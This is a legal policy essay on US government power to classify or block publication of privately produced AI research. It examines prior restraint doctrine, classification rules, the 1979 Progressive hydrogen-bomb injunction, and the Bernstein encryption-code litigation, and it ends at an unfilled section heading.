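# Legal power to restrict or classify privately produced AI research

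## What a government would need in order to stop an AI paper

Governments have wide legal power over their own secrets, but no single law in the United States gives the government power over the discoveries of private people. Instead, statutes on nuclear weapons, exports, patents, sanctions and terrorism each cover some private research under some conditions. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits how officials may use them. These statutes matter more now that private companies produce much of the leading AI research and some officials regard parts of it as dangerous. In 2026 the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

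The example preprint is an invented case. A privately funded US laboratory has found a new training method and wants to post a paper about it on a public server. One of the co-authors is foreign. The laboratory has no government contract or grant, and none of the authors has ever had access to government secrets. Officials hear of the paper and conclude that the method is dangerous. Who could stop the paper, and under what law?

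### Five kinds of release

The laboratory might release other things besides the paper. It could publish the source code used for training, or the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which, with the model's design, make up a working AI model. It could also let customers use a running model while keeping the weights on its own machines, or one of its researchers could explain the method privately to a colleague elsewhere. A lawyer would have to analyse the paper and each of these four other cases separately, even if the same discovery lies behind them all.

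Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, attempt most of this sorting for US law by forecasting what courts would do. On its page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, presents the study as a starting point for future work. Mark and Scher expect a research paper to get the strongest protection. Courts have long defended academic freedom, and they think research from a company would probably be protected too, although a judge might treat it as a less protected kind of speech.

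Source code is a harder case. Engineers write it, read it and argue about it, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely covers training algorithms. But code also makes a machine do something, and courts have taken that function into account when deciding how much protection it deserves. Mark and Scher think model weights probably fall outside the First Amendment altogether, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers are instructions for a machine, not a reader. They acknowledge the counter-argument that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts can't be cleanly separated.

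Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. Mark and Scher treat those answers as the speech of the person using the model, so requiring a government licence for access could burden users' speech even if the weights are not speech. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a company can filter the output of a model it keeps closed, but nobody can take back weights once they are public.

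Private advice is the least visible of the five. Jacobs's *A Troubling Equation in Contracts for Government Funded Scientific Research* examines a secrecy clause in government research contracts that covered papers, conference talks, emails and conversations in the laboratory. Jacobs doubts that the government could enforce the clause against spoken communication, but thinks the threat alone might make researchers censor themselves. Advice to a foreigner carries an extra risk, because export control law can treat the transfer of some technical knowledge as an export. In the preprint example, a foreign colleague already knows the method, so the researchers need to check whether sharing it counted as an export before they post anything.

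### A source of power and a lawful use of it

To stop any of these releases, a US official needs authority from an act of Congress or from a contract that the laboratory signed. The official must also use that authority in a way that survives a First Amendment challenge.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had neither a statute authorising the order it wanted nor sufficient proof of harm. *Classified Documents*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia, describes the case. Daniel Ellsberg, a former official, had given newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to forbid the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to print more of it. The Supreme Court refused. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had passed no law allowing courts to forbid the publication of classified documents, and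 that judges could not make one up. Justice Byron White hinted that he might have voted differently if Congress had authorised such orders. Justice William Brennan relied on the First Amendment and would have demanded proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea.

The history was already classified when the newspapers got it. Mark and Scher observe that classification alone did not prevent anyone from printing it, and the government still had to ask a judge to stop publication.

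A contract can give the government power to restrict publication where no statute does. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review before publication, even though he maintained that his book contained nothing classified. The laboratory behind the example preprint has made no such agreement. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before an agency could set up a general scheme for classifying AI research, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight.

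### Before publication and after it

In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government wanted a prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens. The alternative is later punishment, where the speaker publishes first and answers for it in court. American judges have been much more suspicious of prior restraint than of later punishment at least since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). According to *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* in Justia's annotated Constitution, the Supreme Court in *Near* described later punishment as the appropriate remedy for abuses of press freedom. It allowed prior restraint only in "exceptional cases", which it did little to define. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Court repeated that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional.

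Courts resist punishment after publication less than they resist orders blocking it. White wrote in 1971 that the government could still prosecute the newspapers once they had published. In June 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. Some legal scholars think courts make too much of the distinction, since the threat of prison can silence a writer about as well as an injunction can. The distinction matters a good deal for the example preprint, because a prosecution would come too late to keep the method from anyone who had downloaded the paper. Prosecutors would also need a criminal statute that the authors had broken. Assange's case concerned the government's own documents, which the preprint does not contain.

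For laws that burden speech in other ways, courts use two main tests, and the choice depends largely on whether the law singles out a subject or a message. A law that does must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, whatever its content, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the interest and the law. Mark and Scher give the example of a state that bans cannabis imagery in public service announcements (strict scrutiny) or bans all televised announcements after 10 p.m. (intermediate). Similarly, a ban on papers about one family of training methods would draw strict scrutiny. A rule that every laboratory keep its weights on secured machines would be more likely to face intermediate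 scrutiny, if a court considered weights to be speech at all.

Governments sometimes pass strict scrutiny, and the Supreme Court has accepted national security as a compelling interest. An outright ban on publication is harder to defend. Mark and Scher apply the standard that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, and the Court's own short opinion does not include them, so a later court would have some room to adjust the standard. If it holds, Mark and Scher think a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence, and in September 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI destruction that could provide it. Their doubt is more persuasive because they favour restrictions on dangerous AI research.

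Officials could bring newer evidence today, but it would still have to show that publishing this particular paper's training method would soon lead to a definite and irreparable harm. General alarm about advanced AI would not be enough.

A licence requirement is easier to defend than a ban because the official may grant the licence. Courts have accepted licensing schemes that affect speech when they include certain safeguards, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards for approval and refusal, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Even these safeguards may be unnecessary if the scheme regulates only time, place or manner and ignores content. A licence requirement can hold up a researcher before any judge is involved. Jacobs's 2005 statement that the government cannot classify private science "or otherwise prevent" its sharing without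 a court order is therefore too broad, though it is right about classification.

### Why officials cannot simply classify the paper

Most people would probably think first of classification, in which an official marks the paper secret and the authors have to keep quiet. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed that December, sets the rules for this and remains in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

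Under the order an official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to make an original classification decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls within one of eight subject categories.
4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably lead to damage to national security, and can identify or describe that damage.

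The example preprint would easily meet the first, third and fourth conditions. Many officials have the required authority. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. An official who fears the method can presumably describe the damage it might do. The preprint fails the second condition, ownership, because the laboratory owns the paper, wrote it for its own purposes and controls it. The order's definition of "information" includes the same requirement, so a purely private finding does not count as information under the order.

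The order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security", but the laboratory would have to rely on the ownership limit to protect the preprint. An official who considers the training method dangerous will argue that it is clearly related to national security, and a technique for building better models may not be basic research anyway. Another provision bars classification where there is significant doubt about the need for it, but it creates no right that a court could review.

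The government's power to classify is limited even over companies that do secret work for it. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) applies to contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders. Its *§ 117.13 Classification*, published in the eCFR, covers information that a contractor originates outside its classified contracts. A contractor who thinks this information may need classification must protect it and send it to the interested agency. The information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received, and only if the government wholly or partly owns it, had it produced, or controls it. Since these conditions apply even to a defence contractor's independent work, officials have no stronger claim to classify the work of a laboratory with no government contract.

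The same provision mentions an exception for privately generated Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that US law treats as secret from the moment it exists. Other information is "born in the open", in Zhang and Henderson's phrase, and an official must act to classify it.

A president could delete the ownership requirement without asking Congress, because it appears in an executive order, but this would do little to stop the preprint. *Classification Under Executive Orders*, a history of the system written under an earlier order and hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that such orders generally govern only the executive agencies and cannot override an act of Congress. People who disobey them face administrative penalties, such as a reprimand or the loss of a job. The current order similarly applies its sanctions to government employees and to contractors,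 licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and the penalties it names include suspension, removal and loss of access to classified information. The preprint's authors have neither a government job nor access to classified information. To forbid them to publish, the government would still need a statute and would still have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint.

A laboratory can weaken its position by accepting government money or secrets. AI companies gained a new occasion to do so in June 2026, when the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process is part of a voluntary scheme that the law firm Paul Weiss describes as a 30-day advance review of very capable models. Suppose the laboratory took part, officials showed it a classified benchmark, and the preprint included details of that benchmark.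 The government could then insist that those details were classified. It would have no better claim than before to the training method, which the laboratory developed with its own money and without the government's information.

An official who still wanted to stop the whole paper would have to look beyond ordinary classification. The possible routes, including those open to governments outside the United States, are:

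- nuclear secrecy law
- licences for publishing code
- export controls on technology and model weights
- a licence notice addressed to a single company
- emergency economic powers
- the ban on material support for terrorist groups
- contract terms attached to government money or access
- patent secrecy orders and informal requests
- EU and UK export licences
- Chinese export control and state secrecy law

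## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979: when a court may forbid publication

Nuclear secrecy law comes closest to the power officials would want over the example preprint. It covers work by private people who have never seen a government secret. In 1979 a federal judge relied on it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher consider this the only case in which a court directly addressed "born secret" information.

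### An article built from open sources

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of around 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. Over six months he pieced together a hydrogen bomb design from public literature, visits to weapons facilities and interviews with government employees. The Department of Energy had permitted the visits, and he usually explained why he was there. Someone may have let slip a classified idea, but Morland never had access to classified documents on nuclear weapons.

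According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the department received a copy of the article on February 27, 1979, with a letter from Day asking it to check the technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 2 one of them told the editors that the department did not want to stop the whole article, and offered to help rewrite the secret portions. The magazine's lawyer answered on March 7 that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides.

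### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

The government's claim rested on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of the following:

1. the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
3. the use of that material to produce energy

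Restricted Data excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. It does not matter who produced the data or paid for the work. The ownership requirement that keeps officials from classifying the example preprint does not apply to Restricted Data.

Mark and Scher describe the 1954 version as a partial loosening of the secrecy, meant to encourage civilian nuclear power. It let scientists share nuclear research with industry and let officials declassify data whose release would pose no "undue risk". But it also added weapon design to a definition that had covered only manufacture and utilization.

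The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Doing so with only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose is a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The government relied on the lesser offence in its case against *The Progressive*. A separate section allows the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to violate the Act, so the government need not wait for publication.

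A general training method for AI models is not data about weapons or nuclear material, so the example preprint falls outside the Act. The answer could change if the authors demonstrated their method on a weapon design problem. Any information about the weapon that the model produced could then be Restricted Data, even if the laboratory had used only its own money and public sources.

### Judge Warren's injunction

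On March 26 Warren considered whether to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a full trial. The government had to show that it would probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also had to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side.

Warren based his decision on sworn written statements and did not hear the experts questioned. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, said for the magazine that any competent physicist could derive the manuscript's contents from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, said for the government that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the manuscript. Warren sided with Bethe, finding that the manuscript contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public.

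Warren also thought that combining scattered facts could create something new and dangerous. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor needed no secret document, but few readers of *Life* could have done the same calculation.

Judge Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not believe it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to take full account of how neutrons from one fission can set off others, and that for about a year no nuclear physicist noticed. A short explanation of a basic idea might therefore save another country a good deal of time.

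Warren decided the matter on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct it, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Judge Warren issued the injunction reluctantly, believing it was the first of its kind in American history. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren had offered them a panel of five mediators, made up of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The injunction would follow if either side refused, and he issued it after the offer failed.

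### How the secret got out

Over the next months, the government tried to contain material that was already getting out elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bomb design on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. On June 15 Warren refused to lift the injunction, ruling that such a mistake did not put a document in the public domain. The magazine appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago, where the government made the much broader argument that the First Amendment does not protect "technical data".

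The lawsuit itself revealed information. A group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it in full.

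Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, made the injunction pointless. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing a bomb design he had deduced from public sources without seeing Morland's article. He also gave copies of the letter to several newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16.

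The government then dropped both cases as moot, meaning nothing was left for a court to decide. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1 in a one-word entry. According to The Progressive, Morland's article ran as its cover story that November. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the alleged violations.

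### The standard for a prior restraint

Warren had to fit the injunction into an exception that the Supreme Court had described nearly fifty years earlier. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that a government at war might stop people from obstructing its recruiting or publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". *Near* did not involve military secrets, so the passage only illustrates how extreme the facts would have to be. The examples share some features: an enemy could act on a sailing date within days, and the ship's passengers could not protect themselves.

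The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), left the exception's boundaries unsettled because the unsigned opinion did not define them and each of the nine justices wrote separately. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for an injunction against the press. William Brennan thought even a temporary order required proof of harm comparable to endangering a troopship, and he objected that the government had argued throughout that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm.

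Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, took a position between these justices and the three dissenters. Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but still voted against the injunction. Their votes show that a court applying this test may have to allow publication even when it expects substantial harm. Although only two justices signed Stewart's opinion, lawyers have broadly accepted his wording as the standard for restraints based on national security.

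In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court worked through the evidence for a prior restraint in more detail. A man stood accused of murdering six members of a family in Sutherland, Nebraska, a community of 850 people. To protect the jury from prejudice, a judge had forbidden the press to report confessions and other strongly incriminating information. The justices borrowed a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, who had asked whether the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech. They then considered:

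- the nature and extent of the news coverage
- whether other measures could reduce the harm
- how effectively an order would prevent it

The justices struck down the restraint. The trial judge's prediction about jurors was speculative, and nobody had shown that alternatives would be inadequate. It was also unclear whether an order would work, because rumours would spread through the town by word of mouth and the court had limited power over publishers elsewhere. The justices had few doubts that publicity can gravely harm a trial, but the record did not establish with enough certainty that the harm would happen.

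Justice Lewis Powell added a requirement that bears directly on scientific papers. The threat must come from the particular publicity that the order would restrain, and the order must not be futile because of what others have published or will publish. According to an essay published by the Nebraska Supreme Court, many commentators expected the test to rule out essentially all prior restraints on the press. *Nebraska Press* concerned a fair trial, so a judge in a national security case might apply it less strictly. But it makes sense to ask how probable the harm is and whether the order would prevent it before forbidding any publication.

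### What the statute changed, and why the ruling is weak precedent

For Warren, the "most vital difference" between *Progressive* and the Pentagon Papers case was that Congress had passed a specific statute. In 1971 the government had relied only on the president's inherent powers. The Atomic Energy Act contained a prohibition and allowed the government to seek injunctions. Congress had also already decided that nuclear weapons were dangerous enough to require secrecy, so the judge did not have to decide that alone.

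But a statute does not settle the constitutional question. Stewart wrote that if Congress authorised such lawsuits, courts would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional and whether it applied to the facts. Jacobs likewise concludes that the government must carry the same heavy burden even when it sues over information that is born classified. Warren stated in his formal conclusions of law that the harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

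There is also some doubt about whether the Act covers magazines. It forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but does not mention publishing. Warren read those words to include publication. Douglas had rejected a similar reading of the Espionage Act in 1971, noting that Congress used the word "publish" in some sections but not in the one the government relied on. White had also asked for "express and appropriately limited" authority for prior restraints, but the injunction section of the Atomic Energy Act covers violations of the Act in general.

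The factual findings are also open to challenge. Warren found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' weapons programmes. But his supporting findings were that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation move faster and "could" reduce the time certain countries needed, and Brennan had objected to this kind of claim. Building a hydrogen bomb takes years even with good instructions, so Warren had to stretch the word "immediate" to cover a gradual increase in risk. He also understated the government's 1971 case. He wrote that the government had offered no cogent reason for secrecy beyond possible embarrassment, but Stewart and White had both accepted that some of the documents were harmful.

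The case has little formal authority. One district judge's decision does not bind other judges, and this one was preliminary. Neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court ruled on it. Parker (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later decisions on classification. That is true only in the sense that a judge may find its reasoning persuasive. The case shows that a judge may issue an injunction if the technology is frightening enough, but it gives much less reason to expect the injunction to survive an appeal.

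### Proposals to make AI research secret from birth

Some people who fear advanced AI want Congress to write a similar law for it. Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government. Anyone who published the classified research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. They call research classification a sound policy but do not say that it should take priority over other measures.

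Instead of seeking new legislation, officials might rely on the Defense Production Act, which President Joe Biden invoked in a 2023 order on AI. Mark and Scher argue that the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, so a court would be unlikely to read it as permission to keep research secret. A new statute would have to let the agency move quickly. Review and public comment under ordinary rulemaking can take many months, and by then the agency's definition of a dangerous method might be out of date. Congress could waive some of these steps, and existing exceptions for military functions and emergencies might cover others.

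In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Scher, published a draft treaty to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would have member countries cap the size of training runs and prohibit some research into better AI algorithms. A ban on running certain experiments regulates conduct, so it would be easier to defend in an American court than a ban on describing the results. But even under a treaty, the US government would still be bound by the First Amendment.

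The idea reached a wider public in 2024 through the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an opponent of AI regulation. He said in an interview that Biden administration officials had talked in a private meeting of classifying the mathematics behind AI if necessary, as the government had done with areas of physics during the Cold War. He did not name the officials, and one hostile participant's account is weak evidence that anyone had a plan. The officials would also have needed a new law, because the nuclear precedent they supposedly had in mind rests on an act of Congress that covers weapons and nuclear material, and no equivalent exists for mathematics.

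The best historical argument for secrecy comes from before the Atomic Energy Act. In 1940 physicists who feared a German bomb, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold papers voluntarily. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher cite this history and compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They also note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no widely publicised report describes a non-state group with one, though they acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this limited spread.

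Supporters can add that secrecy is useful even if it only delays the spread of information. Warren argued that other countries might eventually get the bomb, but that a delay could still be very important. For AI, a delay might give defenders time to fix vulnerable software or researchers time to learn how to control a new kind of model.

Critics can reply that nobody could draw the boundary clearly. "Design of atomic weapons" is broad, but a physicist usually knows whether a paper is about a bomb. A method that makes training more efficient might improve a translation system as much as a tool for breaking into computers, and its inventor may not know which capabilities will result. If the law made all such work secret from birth, researchers could commit a crime before realising the law covered their subject. A narrower law might apply only to methods that had produced a specified dangerous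 capability in tests, or require an official to give notice before any duty of secrecy began. But requiring notice would mean that research was no longer secret from birth, and the notice might come too late.

General-purpose knowledge also has more legitimate users than bomb designs. Warren could say that citizens did not need the details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. That claim would be harder to defend for AI, because outside researchers need technical details to check a company's statements about safety. Morland objected that the Act's definition covers the use of nuclear weapons, and therefore the policy that most threatens the nation's survival. A law on AI that covered how governments and companies use the technology would invite the same complaint. The drafters could limit the law to training methods and license outside researchers to see secret work, much as the 1954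 Act opened nuclear data to industry. Licensed researchers could check the work, but they could not tell the public everything they found.

The most serious objection to secrecy may be that others will discover the same result independently. Hansen worked out a bomb design as a hobbyist, and many well-funded laboratories are working on similar AI problems at once. An American law would not bind foreign laboratories, which might find the same method and publish it. Rivals do sometimes miss a result, as the Germans did with graphite, but the physicists who withheld that result could not have known this would happen. Secrecy makes most sense for a surprising method that few people are close to finding. Officials would struggle to identify such a method because they cannot see most of their rivals' unpublished work.

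Enforcement raises further problems. A bomb builder needs rare materials that governments can guard, but Mark and Scher note that the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower. To show how easily information now spreads, they cite the secret military documents that Jack Teixeira leaked, which circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. Prosecutors may also avoid trials that would reveal more secrets. In 2008, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish with passing documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, to an Israeli agent, but they used the espionage laws rather than the Atomic Energy Act. A new AI secrecy law might therefore depend on the threat of penalties that the government would seldom impose.

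### The example preprint before a judge

If the government asked a court to stop the example preprint under current law, it would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. It would have to invoke inherent presidential power, which failed in the Pentagon Papers case. It could cite Warren's remark that the harm alone would have justified an injunction, but that is weak support. The judge would then examine the likely harm.

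**Probability.** Officials would need evidence about this method, such as tests in which models trained with it carried out serious cyberattacks that earlier models could not. They would also have to show that someone with bad intentions could afford the computing power to use it. A prediction that better training methods will eventually produce dangerous models would fail as the Nebraska order did, because a grave harm does not make up for weak evidence that it will occur.

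The government might have a better case on immediacy with AI research than it had against *The Progressive*. A country that read Morland's article still had to build a weapons industry, but a company or government that already has enough chips might apply a new training method within weeks or months. That is still slower than an attack on a ship after a newspaper prints its sailing date. Judges who follow Stewart's wording closely would ask who could use the method soon and what they would do with it.

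**Causation.** The paper can lead to injury only if someone reproduces the method, trains a model and misuses it, and each step makes the harm less direct. The government would have a stronger case if the paper gave complete instructions that removed the last obstacle to a known attack. It would have a weaker case if other laboratories had published most of the method or were about to find it, because Powell's requirement concerns only the harm that this particular publication would cause.

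**Effectiveness.** An injunction could bind the US laboratory, but if the foreign co-author lives abroad, an American court may have no practical way to stop that person from posting the paper. Colleagues may already have drafts, and nobody can recall a paper from a public server once readers have downloaded it. Because publication is hard to undo, the government can more easily prove irreparable harm, but an order is useful only if every copy is still under control. The judge would also ask about milder measures, such as leaving out a few essential settings or delaying the paper while companies repair vulnerable systems. In *Progressive*, the government asked only for the removal of technical passages.

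On these facts, a court should refuse a lasting injunction unless the government has unusually specific evidence. A new statute declaring such methods secret would improve the government's chances by giving it the legal authority it lacks, and perhaps findings by Congress about the danger. An order would still not be effective against a co-author in another country.

A court could still delay the laboratory's publication. A judge who hears senior officials warn of a catastrophe may prefer to block publication while learning the facts, despite Brennan's objections to temporary orders. Warren issued his first order one day after the government sued, and *The Progressive* did not print Morland's article until eight months later.

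## The encryption code lawsuits: whether code and model weights are speech

To stop *The Progressive*, the government had to sue and persuade a judge. A licence requirement is easier for officials because the author has to ask permission and wait for an answer. In the 1990s the United States required export licences for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had developed an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the requirement, and his lawsuit produced the best-known American opinion on whether computer code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, but lawyers and campaigners often cite it as if it were binding.

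### Snuffle and the licence demand

Bernstein designed his method, which he called Snuffle, partly to make a political point, as Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) recounts in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-size output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a public hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Its source code, the human-readable text of the program, filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

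Bernstein described the method in a paper with equations, in source code, and in English instructions that restated the code almost word for word. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. At the time, posting a program online counted as exporting it. According to *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003), Bernstein sued in February 1995 after three years of wrangling. That June the department conceded that the paper needed no licence, but it still claimed control over the code and the English instructions.

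Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco held in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, although she rejected most of Bernstein's complaints that the rules were vague or too broad. Shortly before that ruling, President Bill Clinton had moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which then regulated it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on civilian items, software and technology that also have military uses. Patel struck down the department's new encryption rules in August 1997 but suspended her injunction during the government's appeal, so the rules stayed in force.

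### The licensing scheme and the *Freedman* safeguards

The EAR exempted most software from licensing if it was publicly available or came from fundamental research, but this exemption did not cover encryption software. A printed book of encryption code needed no licence, but a floppy disk with the same code did.

On May 6, 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, relied on sworn statements from cryptographers that source code let them express a method more precisely than English or general mathematics, and let colleagues test it. She compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used source code to express ideas, but it argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint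 because it can control a machine without informing anyone.

Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code, the machine-readable version. She also thought the argument was too broad, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and it would then let the government license speech that a machine might act on.

Having found the code expressive, Fletcher examined how the licensing scheme worked. She applied *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors. Under *Freedman*, a scheme for licensing speech needs these safeguards:

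1. Officials may hold up the speech only for a short, specified time.
2. The speaker can get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must bear the burden of proof there.

The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but set no deadline after a referral. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The scheme therefore failed the first two tests. Fletcher did not decide whether the third applied, because Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether every licensing scheme must meet it. She also objected that officials could grant or refuse a licence based on whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard so loose that she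 thought even a right to go to court would mean little.

Fletcher objected mostly to the procedure, and a government could fix most of the problems she identified. A new scheme with definite criteria, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge might meet her objections while still requiring researchers to get permission. She did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied to the encryption rules. The government also did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so the case did not test the standard from the Pentagon Papers.

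Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He called encryption source code "a building tool" and observed that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He accepted that Bernstein's academic use was expressive and would have let Bernstein argue for an exemption, but would not have struck down the whole scheme. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but conceded that Nelson had a valid point about the code's function. Bright suggested the Supreme Court might need to settle the matter.

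### How the opinion lost its force

The Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion before the Supreme Court could review it. Chief Judge Procter Hug's order of September 30, 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrew the opinion and announced that a majority of the circuit's active judges had voted to have a larger panel rehear the case. The opinion therefore binds no court, not even the trial courts of the Ninth Circuit, though judges elsewhere may still find its reasoning persuasive.

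The rehearing never took place either. In early 2000 the government loosened its rules for publicly available encryption code, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein amended his complaint because he still found the new rules too burdensome. His lawyers had objected that researchers who posted code online had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, though nobody had to report code published on paper.

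At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat of prosecution, but said he could return to court if one arose. As in *Progressive*, the government avoided a final ruling on appeal, this time by relaxing its rules and promising restraint.

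Bernstein's challenge to the encryption controls put pressure on the government, and the rules changed, but the litigation produced no binding authority for the principle that code is speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers helped represent Bernstein, credits the challenge with helping to establish that principle.

### Karn, Junger and Corley

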